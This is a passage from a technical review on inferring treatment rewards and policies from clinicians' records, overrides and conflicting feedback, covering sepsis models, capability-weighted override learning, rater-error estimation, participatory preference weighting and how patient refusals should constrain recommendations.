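Yu, Liu and Zhao first tried apprenticeship learning, which adjusts the reward until the policy's average results resemble the experts', but it never converged. They attributed this to the length of stays and the number of intubations, which depended partly on shortages of intensive-care beds and on doctors' personal habits. Their second method converged, but the data still reflected those shortages and habits.

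### Allowing for clinicians' mistakes

A less strict assumption is that clinicians try to choose the best treatment for each patient but sometimes get it wrong. Luckett, Laber and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, built a method on this assumption for a single choice between two treatments. The method combines two outcomes into a weighted sum, with ω as the weight on the first. It estimates each treatment's effect on each outcome, finds the best treatment for every patient at many values of ω, and checks how well the treatments found at each value account for the clinicians' choices.

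Suppose the rule for ω = 0.3 agrees with clinicians in 55 of 100 patients and the rule for ω = 0.6 agrees in 70. In its simplest form, the method chooses 0.6 and estimates that clinicians pick the best treatment 70% of the time. But a rule that agreed in only 30 patients would fit the data just as well, because clinicians who are wrong 70% of the time are as predictable as those who are right 70% of the time. Luckett and colleagues prove that the true weight can be recovered if clinicians always do better than a coin toss. In their simulations, when clinicians were right 80% of the time, 100 patients were enough to estimate the weight accurately.

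They then applied the method to records of people with bipolar disorder, for whom antidepressants may relieve depression but bring on mania. Across six versions of the analysis, the estimated chance that a patient had received the best treatment was between 43% and 49%, lower than the 50% expected from choosing at random. The simplest version, which weighed depression against mania, gave 43%. Since the method looks for the rule whose rate of agreement with clinicians' choices is furthest from 50%, no weight it tried can have matched those choices in more than 57% of patients. Either the clinicians were pursuing something other than these two outcomes, or the model's estimates of the treatment effects were wrong.

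The weights were also unstable. The weight on depression was 4% when preferences were held the same for all patients, but averaged 33% when they could vary between patients. In the second version, health insurance had the largest estimated effect on patients' preferences, though the estimate was very imprecise. Insurance can determine which drugs a patient gets, but it is weak evidence of how much the patient minds being depressed.

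The results were better for the treatment rules than for the weights. Estimated scores for both depression and mania were better under the version with varying preferences than under the care patients had received. If the records contain everything that affected both treatment and outcome, that version is an improvement however the two outcomes are weighted.

Another way to deal with clinicians' mistakes is to remove them from the data. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) inferred one reward from all clinicians' treatment of 6,224 patients with sepsis and another from the treatment of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure. They ranked patients' care by how far it fell short under the relevant reward, discarded the worst half in their main analysis, and inferred the reward again. In the sepsis group, the new policy raised the reward much more for Black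 patients than for White patients, which may mean that Black patients had received worse care. But the reward came from what most clinicians did, so a gain means only that treatment moved closer to common practice. If one doctor had correctly given less fluid years before everyone else, this method would have discarded that doctor's patients as examples of poor care.

Treatment choices can also be judged by patient outcomes instead of by what most clinicians do. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) ranks whole courses of care, divides the credit among the individual decisions, and concentrates on the decisions where expert and failed care differed. With this method, the doctor who gave less fluid may no longer be counted as wrong. But as with discharge summaries, patients who would have recovered anyway make their treatment look good.

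### When the record leaves out the reason

Correct decisions can look like mistakes if the database lacks the facts they were based on. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which treatment A is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B is best for the rest. If every doctor chooses correctly but nobody records blood pressure, the usual methods will rate B as the better treatment and count a quarter of the decisions as wrong.

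Benac and colleagues estimate how much information may be missing, though they can't recover it. They fit one reward for everyone, hold it fixed, and find the smallest adjustments for individual patients that would make the doctors' choices look close to optimal. If the adjustments are large, a developer should be wary of training anything on the data. However, the method assumes the doctors were right, so a habit with no medical basis would also show up as missing information.

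Intensive care records sometimes don't show that a patient or family has chosen comfort care, in which doctors withdraw life support and concentrate on relieving symptoms. The database may then show only that a doctor lowered a very sick patient's vasopressor dose. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, warn that a model trained to imitate doctors may learn to lower the dose for patients who want full treatment. They cite a review in which the share of intensive-care deaths that followed withdrawal of treatment ranged from 0% to 84%, so the problem could range from trivial to severe depending on the hospital.

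Ren and Liao compared two sepsis models. The first was trained to copy doctors' doses, and its inputs included the doses already given. The second did not have earlier doses as inputs and was trained partly to maximise a reward. They tested both by changing only the lactate in real patients' records. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and guidelines recommend more intensive treatment when it is high. As lactate rose, the second model increased its combined dose of fluid and vasopressor by about 10%. The first cut its dose by about 15%, then partly reversed the cut at extreme levels. Yet the first model was better by the usual measures. Its average squared error in predicting doctors' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for the second, and its estimated value was slightly higher.

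The test shows that a model can predict doctors well and still respond to a danger sign in the wrong direction. It doesn't show that comfort care was the cause, because Ren and Liao inferred this without labels for patients' goals. The altered patients were also unrealistic, since their lactate stayed very high for a full day while nothing else changed. The two models differed in many ways, so the comparison can't show which difference helped.

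The second model is also unsafe for some patients, because without information about their goals it may recommend more treatment for someone who has asked for none. A better remedy is to record each patient's goals of care and give them to the model as an input, or at least to remove from the training data any decisions made after a switch to comfort care. The audit should then include some patients who want comfort care, for whom a rising dose is wrong.

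There is still a reasonable case for imitating clinicians. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) use decision trees to group similar patients and recommend the treatment that clinicians chose most often in each group. They estimate that such policies would do better on average than current care in rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis. This is plausible, because following the most common choice removes the quirks of individual doctors. But the policy still reflects any unrecorded reason that most of the group shared. For example, if most patients in a group had chosen comfort care, the policy would recommend it to the others.

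### What an override can mean

An override is easier to interpret than an old treatment record because the clinician saw a specific recommendation and did something else. Overrides are also common. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%.

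Poly and colleagues report that reviewers judged many of these overrides appropriate, from 29.4% to 100% depending on the study. Common reasons for overriding were that the doctor would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, only 28 of 382 alerts were clinically relevant, although the researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. These rates may not carry over to treatment policies, because an alert warns about a drug the doctor has already decided to prescribe, while a policy suggests a treatment.

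In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have been wrong to treat overrides mainly as failures. Their framework is for long-term illnesses such as heart failure, where the same clinicians see the same patients for months and can find out what happened. A clinician can accept, modify or reject a recommendation. Modifications are the most informative, since a doctor who halves the suggested dose shows that the drug was about right but the dose should be lower. The framework sorts overrides into five types.

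| Type | Example | What the system should update |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the clinician knows something the system doesn't | The patient says she hasn't been taking her tablets | The information it holds about patients |
| Judgement: same facts, different medical opinion | An experienced doctor won't start a drug because the patient's potassium is high | The reward |
| Workflow: the clinician agrees but can't act yet | There is no time to explain the drug at this visit | Nothing |
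| Protocol: a local rule takes priority | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The information it holds about the organisation |
| Capability: the clinician lacks the skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner who has never started the drug refers the patient to a cardiologist | Its estimate of the clinician's capability, and the support it offers |

Patients who say no have no row of their own. Their refusals fit best under context, because the clinician has learned something about the patient that the system didn't know. If the system files a refusal under judgement instead, it will learn that the drug is worse for similar patients, including those who would have wanted it. Singh and colleagues do list "patient preference" among the reasons a clinician could select on screen, and a developer would do well to make it a sixth type. (What to do when patient and clinician disagree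 is a separate problem.)

Clinicians rarely say which type an override is, so a program has to infer it from the alternative they chose, their past overrides, any reason they gave and what their colleagues did. The program estimates the probability that each override belongs to each type. A doctor who replaces one dose with another probably has a medical reason, while one who always refers heart-failure patients elsewhere may lack confidence. These are guesses, and the comparison with colleagues is risky, as the next example shows.

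### Fifty clinicians and a difficult recommendation

Guidelines recommend drugs called SGLT2 inhibitors for many patients with heart failure, and Singh and colleagues put the reduction in hospital admissions for heart failure at about 26%. In their example, a system recommends starting one of these drugs, and 35 of 50 primary-care clinicians override it. The clinicians don't dispute the evidence, but they have little experience with the drug and would rather send the patient to a cardiologist. A system that only counts votes will rank referral above the drug and stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias, the loss of recommendations that are correct but difficult to carry out.

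Their solution is to give capable clinicians more influence. Each clinician has a capability score κ between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine, and the score sets a weight:

β = β₀ + β₁κ

P(clinician prefers a′ to r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(a′) − R(r))))

Here r is the recommendation, a′ is what the clinician did instead, R is the reward, and β₀ and β₁ are positive constants. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a separate β for each clinician. If the reward for a′ is one point higher than for r, a clinician with β = 3 chooses a′ 95% of the time and one with β = 1 chooses it 73% of the time. The fitting procedure also weights each clinician's contribution by β.

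Suppose the other 15 clinicians accept the recommendation. Let D be the reward for starting the drug minus the reward for referral. The program raises or lowers D to fit the 50 choices. Starting from D = 0, each acceptance pushes it up in proportion to β², because β enters twice, and each override pushes it down in the same way. The fitted D is therefore positive only if

15 × β(capable)² > 35 × β(less capable)²

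The capable group's weight must be more than √(35/15), or about 1.53, times the other group's. If β had entered only once, it would have to be more than 2.33 times the other group's.

Singh and colleagues give the less capable group a κ of about 0.2. Suppose the capable group's κ is 0.9 and β₀ is 1. If β₁ is 0.5, the weights are 1.45 and 1.10, a ratio of 1.32, and the system still wrongly learns that referral is better. If β₁ is 2, the weights are 2.8 and 1.4, a ratio of 2, and the system learns the right answer. The paper describes the framework as "robust to suppression bias by construction", but the result depends on β₀ and β₁, and the paper gives no values for them.

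The model gets the sign right but still describes these clinicians poorly. With weights of 2.8 and 1.4, it predicts that 58% of the less capable group will start the drug, but none of them did. The formula treats low capability as random choice, whereas these clinicians all avoid the same unfamiliar task. A model with a separate penalty for unfamiliar treatments would fit them better.

### How the majority can decide who is capable

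The example so far assumes that we know which clinicians are capable. In practice, the system has to estimate this too, by alternating between two steps.

1. Hold the reward fixed. Clinicians whose choices it predicts well get a high capability score, and the rest get a low one.
2. Hold the capability scores fixed and fit the reward again, using the new weights.

It repeats these steps until neither result changes much.

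Suppose it starts by weighting all clinicians equally. The 35 who choose referral outnumber the 15 who choose the drug, so the first reward favours referral. The next step rates the 35 as capable because they agree with this reward, and the 15 as incapable, even though only the 15 were following the guideline. If the weights are now 3 and 1, the push towards referral is 35 × 3² = 315 and the push towards the drug is 15 × 1² = 15, which makes the mistake much harder to reverse.

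If the system starts by treating the 15 as the capable group, the push towards the drug is 15 × 3² = 135 against 35, and this result sustains itself in the same way as the other. The overrides don't show which result is correct. A real capability score would cover all of a clinician's decisions about heart failure, so the 15 might still be rated as capable if they agreed with their colleagues about other drugs.

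Singh and colleagues recognise the circularity and plan to start from rough capability estimates based on credentials, years of experience and specialty. But they would also give all overrides equal weight for the first four to eight weeks, when the majority's view is most likely to take hold. It would be safer to use the rough estimates from the first day, or to delay any update to the reward.

### Checking the result against outcomes

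Their main safeguard is to check the finished reward against cases with known patient outcomes that they kept out of the training. If the actions that the reward favours are associated with worse outcomes, they reject it and start again with stronger assumptions about who is capable.

This can break the circle, but only if the comparison reflects cause and effect. Suppose clinicians refer their sickest patients to cardiologists and start the others on the drug themselves. More of the referred patients will end up in hospital even if referral was the right decision. Singh and colleagues say that developers will have to match or weight patients to make the two groups comparable, and will need further methods when treatment and illness keep affecting each other. They name these methods but don't develop them, and none of the methods can adjust for a clinician's unrecorded reasons for choosing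 a treatment.

The right decision may also depend on who carries it out. A nurse practitioner who starts the drug without knowing how to monitor it could do more harm than a slow referral would, but the reward depends only on the patient, the treatment and the organisation. Singh and colleagues propose that the system help the clinician by showing that the patient's kidney function and potassium are acceptable and suggesting when to repeat the blood tests. That may well be enough, but until someone has tested it, an inexperienced clinician's decision to refer could be sensible.

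Some outcomes are missing from the database because patients change insurers or get treatment elsewhere. Records also capture deaths and hospital stays better than gradual decline or a worse quality of life. The check is therefore weakest for some of the outcomes that patients with a long illness may care about most.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge other ways the framework can fail. If the most capable clinicians share a bad habit, giving them more weight spreads it faster. These clinicians may also treat patients from minority groups differently for no medical reason, and nothing in the framework stops a system from learning this. Acceptances can also mislead. In their example, one clinician accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought, and the system at first counts this as informed agreement. Such behaviour is likely given the workload they estimate, in which a clinician with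 200 patients receives 400 to 600 recommendations a week, or about one every five minutes of a 40-hour week.

The worst failure is the hardest to detect. Suppose an organisation has taught its clinicians to avoid referring patients to cardiologists. They override the system's referral suggestions, and it gradually stops making them, so there is nothing left to override. The few patients who needed a cardiologist get worse, but their records show only that their heart failure progressed. Because override rates are low and the capability scores have settled, the system appears to be working well on every routine measure.

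To catch this, Singh and colleagues propose comparing recommendations with guidelines, occasionally bringing back low-ranked ones using held-out cases, and tracking what the system no longer recommends. The tracking takes little work, since a hospital can count how often each type of recommendation appears every month and ask a clinician to look into any that is disappearing.

The framework is still a proposal. It came out of work at Altitude, a company whose platform has a single deployment. The paper reports no results but says that validation is under way. Anyone can check the arithmetic above, but it is unknown whether real overrides can be sorted into five types or used to estimate capability.

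### Payment contracts in the reward

The framework's most contentious feature is that the reward depends on how the organisation gets paid. Singh and colleagues write the reward as R(s, a, c), where s is the patient's state, a is the treatment and c is the contract, so the same treatment for the same patient can have different values under different contracts.

A system that learns from clinicians' choices has good reason to account for how they are paid. Under fee-for-service, where each visit or procedure earns a fee, a referral brings in money and reduces the clinician's risk of blame. A system that ignores this may learn a billing habit as if it were a medical opinion. Contracts also affect what a clinic can do. An organisation paid for good results may have hired pharmacists and written protocols for starting heart-failure drugs. One paid by the visit may only be able to refer, in which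 case a recommendation to start the drugs in the clinic would be of little use to the patient.

But explaining past choices is different from deciding what to recommend. If the contract is part of the reward, two patients with the same illness and wishes can get different advice because of who pays. This is the same problem as in the growth-hormone case, except that the insurer's interest is in the reward, where it is harder to spot than in a prompt. The paper is inconsistent on this. It says that the right action combines clinical value with economic context, but later says that the reward model should learn which action is clinically correct for the patient's condition.

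Singh and colleagues answer that the contract should be a good one, and they favour ACCESS, a model from the US agency that runs Medicare, which pays when a patient reaches a target such as controlled blood pressure within a year. This rewards results over visits, but it also gives an organisation less reason to help a patient who can't reach the target, or one who has reached it and still feels ill. Komorowski and colleagues warned about short-term targets in critical care, and their warning is a reason for caution here too. A better contract also might not prevent the missing referrals, because Singh and colleagues' example of them is set in an organisation paid for value.

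Most of the benefit is available without putting the contract in the reward. A developer can split the explanation of each choice in two:

log-odds of choosing a′ over r = β × (V(a′) − V(r)) + effect of the contract

V is the value of each treatment to the patient and doesn't depend on payment. The second term accounts for whatever the contract adds, and the system ranks treatments by V alone. If a clinic can't provide the best treatment, the screen should show this along with the best available alternative, so that the patient can decide whether to go elsewhere.

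Separating the two terms requires data from several organisations with different contracts, because the contract may never vary within a single organisation. A company with one deployment can't separate them yet, but it can still run the audit described earlier by changing only the contract and checking whether the recommended treatment changes.

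## Handling noisy and conflicting feedback

With every form of feedback, people disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier answers. Some of this disagreement is noise, as when a tired doctor misreads a case. Some comes from differences in skill, which Singh and colleagues tried to account for with capability weights. The rest comes from differences in values, such as whether a patient would give up a month of life for comfort. These sources look alike in pooled data but need different remedies. Averaging reduces noise, and weighting can reduce the influence of unskilled raters, but people with different values may need different recommendations.

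### Two explanations for a 60/40 split

Suppose a developer describes a strong painkiller and a mild one to 100 patients and asks which they would take. Sixty choose the strong drug and 40 the mild one. This split could mean that each patient prefers the drug they chose and would give the same answer next week. It could also mean that all 100 prefer the strong drug, but the question is so confusing that each patient has a 40% chance of giving the wrong answer.

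The Bradley-Terry model gives the same result in both cases, a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, in favour of the strong drug. But if the disagreement is real, 40 patients should have the mild drug. If it is error, everyone should have the strong one, and a policy that trusted each patient's answer would give 40 of them the wrong drug.

To find out which explanation is right, the developer can ask the same patients again once they have had time to forget their first answers.

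| | Strong both times | Mild both times | Changed answer | Bradley-Terry gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable disagreement | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.41 |
| One shared view, 40% error | 36 | 16 | 48 | 0.41 |

Comparing one patient with another would not have helped, because two patients picked at random agree about 52% of the time in either case.

Real data usually fall in between. If everyone has the same error rate e, a person gives the same answer twice with probability (1 − e)² + e². Repeat agreement of 82% therefore implies an error rate of 10%. At that rate, an observed split of 60 to 40 comes from a true split of 62.5 to 37.5, so most of the disagreement is real.

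Repeating a question does not reveal a false belief that shapes the answer every time. Suppose 40 patients choose a mild drug over a strong one, and all of them wrongly believe that the strong one will damage their kidneys. They will give the same answer each time, so their choice will look like it reflects their values. The developer can test for this by correcting the belief and asking again. Patients who then switch were misinformed, while those who don't probably do mind the side effects more.

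People may also understand the question differently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper about the ratings used to train chatbots, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative and another takes to mean emotionally supportive. Both raters can be consistent, so researchers can find the problem only by asking them what they meant or analysing their answers to related questions.

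### How consistent clinicians are

Clinical studies often report how well raters agree with each other but not how well they agree with themselves. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) measured both in *From Days to Minutes*. They work for AnsibleHealth, a company that monitors patients at home, and they wanted a human standard for testing its AI agent. Three physicians and three nurse practitioners sorted 500 readings of blood pressure, oxygen and weight into four levels of urgency, with three clinicians judging each reading. On average, two clinicians chose the same level 59.7% of the time. Each clinician also judged 20 readings repeatedly, and they agreed with themselves 75.8% of the time on average, ranging from 55% to 95%.

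These clinicians agreed with themselves more than with each other, which suggests stable differences as well as noise. The gap may be larger than it looks, because the 75.8% self-agreement seems to be the share of readings that a clinician gave the same level all five times, which is harder to achieve than matching twice. The paper calls this figure pairwise agreement, but the underlying table counts matches out of 20 readings that each clinician saw five times. However, 20 readings per clinician is a small sample, and they may have been easier than the rest.

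In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI answers met a criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Differences in how lenient physicians were overall explained 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% could be noise or steady differences of opinion about particular cases, but there is no way to tell which because no physician judged the same case twice. Physicians may also hold different values despite the low 2.4% figure, since two physicians can approve the same share of answers but disagree about which ones.

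Physicians in the study disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context. They disagreed on 13.2% of cases where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself. A developer should therefore clarify ambiguous questions and add missing context before paying for more opinions. This will remove only some of the disagreement, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

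Agreement also depends on what people have to judge. In *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors*, five experts agreed almost perfectly (0.929, where 1 is perfect), but they only had to say how closely AI advice matched a decision a specialist panel had already made. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions on a nine-point scale, considering only medical benefit and harm to the patient. For actions that were appropriate or inappropriate, rather than uncertain, all three ratings fell within a three-point range 95.5% of the time.

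Agreement was weaker when raters had to judge overall quality or choose between alternatives. In *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma*, four raters scored AI advice for 151 patients and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.633, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, nine physicians picked the better of two AI-written notes, and pairs of them agreed 62% to 74% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The 25 physicians who answered Chandak and colleagues' ethical dilemmas reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.244, on the same scale as alpha.

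Agreement doesn't always fall as questions move from facts to values. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians who rated an AI triage tool gave exactly the same score for its use of jargon 90% of the time, but for the accuracy of its diagnoses only 25% of the time. Their diagnosis scores were within one point of each other, on a six-point scale, 77.5% of the time. Experts can disagree about a fact when they haven't been given the answer, so a developer can't tell from low agreement alone that values are involved, and needs the repeat ratings.

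### Estimating each person's errors

Some questions have a right answer, such as whether a dose was dangerous. For these a developer can do better than a majority vote. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for combining doctors' assessments of patients when nobody knows the true answers. It works like this:

1. Take the majority's answer to each case as a first guess at the truth.
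2. For each rater, work out how often they say "dangerous" when the dose is dangerous, and how often they say it when the dose is safe.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each dose is dangerous.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the program has settled on rates for three raters, and they disagree about a new case.

| Rater | Answer | Chance of this answer if the dose is dangerous | Chance of this answer if it is safe |
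|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe | 5% | 95% |
| B | Dangerous | 70% | 30% |
| C | Dangerous | 70% | 30% |
| All three together | | 2.45% | 8.55% |

The last row is the product of the figures above it. If half of all such doses are dangerous, the probability that this one is dangerous is 2.45 / (2.45 + 8.55), or 22%, although a majority vote would have labelled it dangerous.

The program can identify A as the best rater without an answer key. With these rates, A agrees with each of the others in 68% of cases, while B and C agree with each other in only 58%. If the raters make their mistakes independently, the simplest explanation is that A makes fewer. But if B and C tend to make the same mistakes, the program may treat A as wrong, just as capability scores learned from overrides can favour a mistaken majority. Developers should include some cases with known answers to guard against this.

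Each rater needs more than one error rate. In Kim and colleagues' study, one nurse practitioner gave the top level to only one of the eight readings that two colleagues judged to be emergencies. The nurse still marked 20 of the 21 readings that needed action within a day as at least urgent. A single accuracy score would make the nurse look generally unreliable. Separate rates would show that the nurse rarely uses the top level, so a rating of "urgent" from this nurse is little evidence against an emergency. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, similarly notes, of models that give each rater one reliability score, that the same person may be reliable on some topics and much less so on others.

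The method fails badly when the question has no right answer. Suppose 60 raters always choose longer life and 40 always choose comfort. Because the method assumes one correct answer, it estimates that the 60 are always right and the 40 always wrong. It then counts each vote for comfort as further evidence for longer life, since reliably wrong answers are also informative. It therefore treats longer life as almost certainly correct, even though 40% of the raters chose comfort.

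### Keeping different values apart

If people give the same answers when asked again, even after learning the relevant facts, the developer should treat their disagreement as one of values. A difference in values should also show up in their answers to other questions. A person who picks the mild painkiller for comfort will probably lean towards comfort in other cases, whereas someone who misread the question will not. A program can group people by such patterns and fit separate scores for each group.

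Identifying hidden types of rater takes several answers from each person, with a record of who gave them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between two options are not enough on their own to identify these types, and that rankings of three or more are necessary, so it is worth asking at least some people to rank three or more treatments.

Without such groups, a model's scores may not show the disagreement at all. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined models trained on pooled comparisons, some on the combined label and some on every rater's label. When raters had split, the models still predicted differences in reward about as large as when raters had agreed, so the split could not be seen from the scores alone.

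Groups are useful for checking a policy, but if a patient can answer questions, the recommendation should depend on that patient's own weights.

Dropping inconsistent raters can remove noise, but it can also change the values represented in the data. Some answers do deserve to be dropped. Ghafouri and colleagues found a person who had scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. But in one dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This may be partly because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In a clinic, the patients who give inconsistent answers may also be the ones who find the choice hardest and most need help, and a policy trained without them would suit them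 least.

### Which disagreements to discuss

Some cases will remain unresolved and will need discussion. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes disagreements that signal an error from those that clinicians can defend. Someone should settle whether an AI-written note kept the instruction to seek emergency care, because that is a matter of fact. Whether the note is complete enough is partly a matter of opinion, so Abou Mrad and colleagues would keep the differing answers and report the range.

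Published studies handle disagreement between annotators differently. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) sent every disagreement between two annotators to a senior haematologist, whose answer became the reference and who also recorded whether the disagreement would have changed a clinical decision. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) had two oncologists label 50 lung cancer cases and kept their disagreements as data. A developer can combine the two approaches by discussing only the disagreements that would change treatment, settling the facts, and recording any remaining difference in values. Differences in values stay on record because a senior doctor, though able to say what a scan shows, has no special insight into how much pain a month of life is worth.

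Discussion can also show that a majority was wrong. Kim and colleagues had two physicians review the 17 readings that the AI agent had placed at least two levels above the clinicians' majority. The majority had called nine of these "not an issue", but neither physician gave any of the 17 that rating. The physicians could read the agent's reasoning before they decided, which weakens this evidence. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammogram study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. Reviewers should therefore write down their own answer before they see anyone else's, including the AI's.

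### PiPrO: one weight for two groups

Patients and clinicians may still differ as groups. Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, propose a way for a program to learn how much each should count. PiPrO starts with two descriptions of the same case, one from the community's point of view and one from the physicians'. A language model turns each description into a list of numbers, and a small network turns each list into a score. PiPrO then combines the scores:

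combined score = α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score

The weight α sets how much the community's score counts relative to the physicians', from 0 (only the physicians' score counts) to 1 (only the community's does). The program converts the combined score into a yes-or-no recommendation and receives a reward when the recommendation matches the feedback from each group. It tries different values of α and moves towards those that earn more reward.

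Templin and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases and the feedback on them, without involving any real patients or physicians. Each case had one true outcome, such as whether a patient takes their medication. The simulated community gave feedback on every case, but the researchers flipped some of its answers at random. The simulated physicians gave feedback on only some cases, and their answers were biased towards saying that the patient would take the medication.

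α fell as the community's feedback got noisier, which gave the physicians' feedback more weight, and rose as the physicians' feedback became more biased. It stayed near one half when the noise and bias increased together, and rose close to 1 when there was neither.

The learned α moves in a sensible direction, but too far. When Templin and colleagues fixed α at different values, predictions were most accurate between about 0.4 and 0.6 in all four conditions they tested. Yet when only one group's feedback was poor, the learned α tended to move towards 0 or 1. The form of the reward helps to explain this. If the recommendations match the community's feedback 90% of the time and the physicians' 80% of the time, the weighted reward is 0.9α + 0.8(1 − α), or 0.8 + 0.1α, which is highest when α is 1. A small advantage for one group is therefore enough to reduce the other's weight to 0, unless something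 else limits α. PiPrO includes a mild penalty for extreme values, but it was evidently too weak to prevent this.

Even a better-behaved α could not settle a conflict of values. In the simulation, both groups report on the same true outcome, so they disagree only when at least one of them is wrong. But Templin and colleagues motivate their work with a survey about cholesterol-lowering drugs in which patients ranked how and how often they take the drug second and third out of six features, after the risk of liver damage. Physicians ranked those two features last, and "neither perspective is wrong", they write. Consistency is a reason to trust someone's report of a fact, but not to put their priorities above another person's. If physicians answered such surveys more consistently, a weight learned from reliability would still move towards them, and patients who hate injections would be more likely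 to get one.

PiPrO also uses one α for every case and every question. Dividing the questions between the groups would be better. Clinicians and trial data can supply the chance of liver damage with each drug, and patients can say how much a weekly injection matters to them.

### Why no averaging rule is neutral

A developer might give up on learning a weight and count everyone equally. This still leaves a choice of how to count. Suppose 100 patients rank three treatments:

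- 40 put surgery first, then a drug, then monitoring
- 35 put monitoring first, then the drug, then surgery
- 25 put the drug first, then monitoring, then surgery

Each of the three treatments wins under some reasonable voting rule. If the treatment with the most first choices wins, that is surgery, with 40. If the treatment with the fewest first choices is eliminated and those votes go to the voters' second choices, monitoring beats surgery by 60 to 40. If the treatments are compared in pairs, the drug beats surgery by 60 to 40 and monitoring by 65 to 35.

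Ranking options by pooled Bradley-Terry scores is another voting rule, so a developer who fits the model this way has chosen a rule, whether or not they meant to. When people compare every pair equally often, the scores rank the options by total wins. Here the drug has 125 wins, monitoring 95 and surgery 80, which is a defensible ranking.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into one overall ranking can always respect unanimous preferences, compare two options using only how people rank those two, and avoid letting one person decide everything. Adding up scores instead of rankings avoids the theorem, but then someone must decide whether one patient's 9 out of 10 for nausea is as bad as another's.

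Rules that look technical involve the same kind of choice. Wu and colleagues call a harm severe only if all three physicians do, and otherwise lower it by one level. This keeps one alarmed rater from dominating the results, but it also lets one rater who sees less harm overrule two colleagues. A cautious hospital might prefer to let one alarmed rater overrule the other two. Juries of language models don't avoid the problem. Chandak and colleagues point out that choosing the models and how to weight their votes is also a value-laden decision.

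The objection matters less in treatment than in an election, because patients don't all have to get the same treatment. Pooling is unavoidable only for shared decisions, such as a ward's default dose or the priorities to assume for patients who can't answer. For these, the hospital should choose a rule in advance, say who chose it, and check whether another reasonable rule would have changed the recommendation.

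### Simulated negotiation

Another approach is to have software agents bargain on behalf of the doctor and the patient. Templin and colleagues describe a 2025 system by Chen, Lu, Liu and Hong in which each side's agent has preferences about matters such as cost, effectiveness and side effects. The agents take turns making offers until they agree on a treatment, and reinforcement learning improves their bargaining strategies. A related system uses fuzzy logic to represent preferences that people are unsure about. The aim is an agreement that satisfies both sides or balances their satisfaction.

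Such a program might find a compromise that neither person had considered, such as a weaker drug with an earlier follow-up visit. But bargaining power can affect the outcome as much as the patient's needs do. In the standard economic model of alternating offers, the side that loses less by waiting gets more, and in real life the person in pain usually has more to lose. If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10% for the doctor's agent and 20% for the patient's agent, and the doctor's agent makes the first offer, it gets about 71% of what is at stake.

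Negotiation also treats the doctor as having a personal interest to defend. A doctor who argues against a drug is usually making a claim about what it will do to the patient. If the claim is right, the patient needs to hear it, and it shouldn't be traded for a concession on cost. Because an agreement between two agents is not the patient's consent, the program's result is best used as a suggestion for the real conversation.

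### When a refusal is a limit

The system can combine preferences in a weighted sum, but it should remove any validly refused treatment from the list before scoring the options.

Suppose a blood transfusion scores 0.95 and the best alternative scores 0.70. If the system subtracts 0.2 because the patient has refused blood, the transfusion still ranks first, at 0.75. A penalty of 0.3 would protect this patient, but not one whose best alternative scores 0.60. Counting the refusal as one vote alongside three doctors' votes is even worse. Whatever the numbers, a large enough benefit or enough other people can outweigh the patient's refusal.

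A refusal should have this force when the patient can make the decision, understands what is likely to happen without the treatment, is not acting under pressure, and is refusing this particular treatment. A patient who says "I'd rather avoid needles" may only be stating a preference, which belongs in the weights, so the clinician should ask whether they are refusing the treatment. If the patient's capacity is in doubt, a clinician has to assess it. The system must not infer incapacity from the patient's disagreement with it.

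Physicians seem to agree more on questions of this kind than on ethical dilemmas in general. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, a panel reached a kappa of 0.77 on 44 hypothetical cases about patient autonomy, including consent, capacity and confidentiality. That figure covers all 44 cases, only seven of which concerned refusal of treatment.

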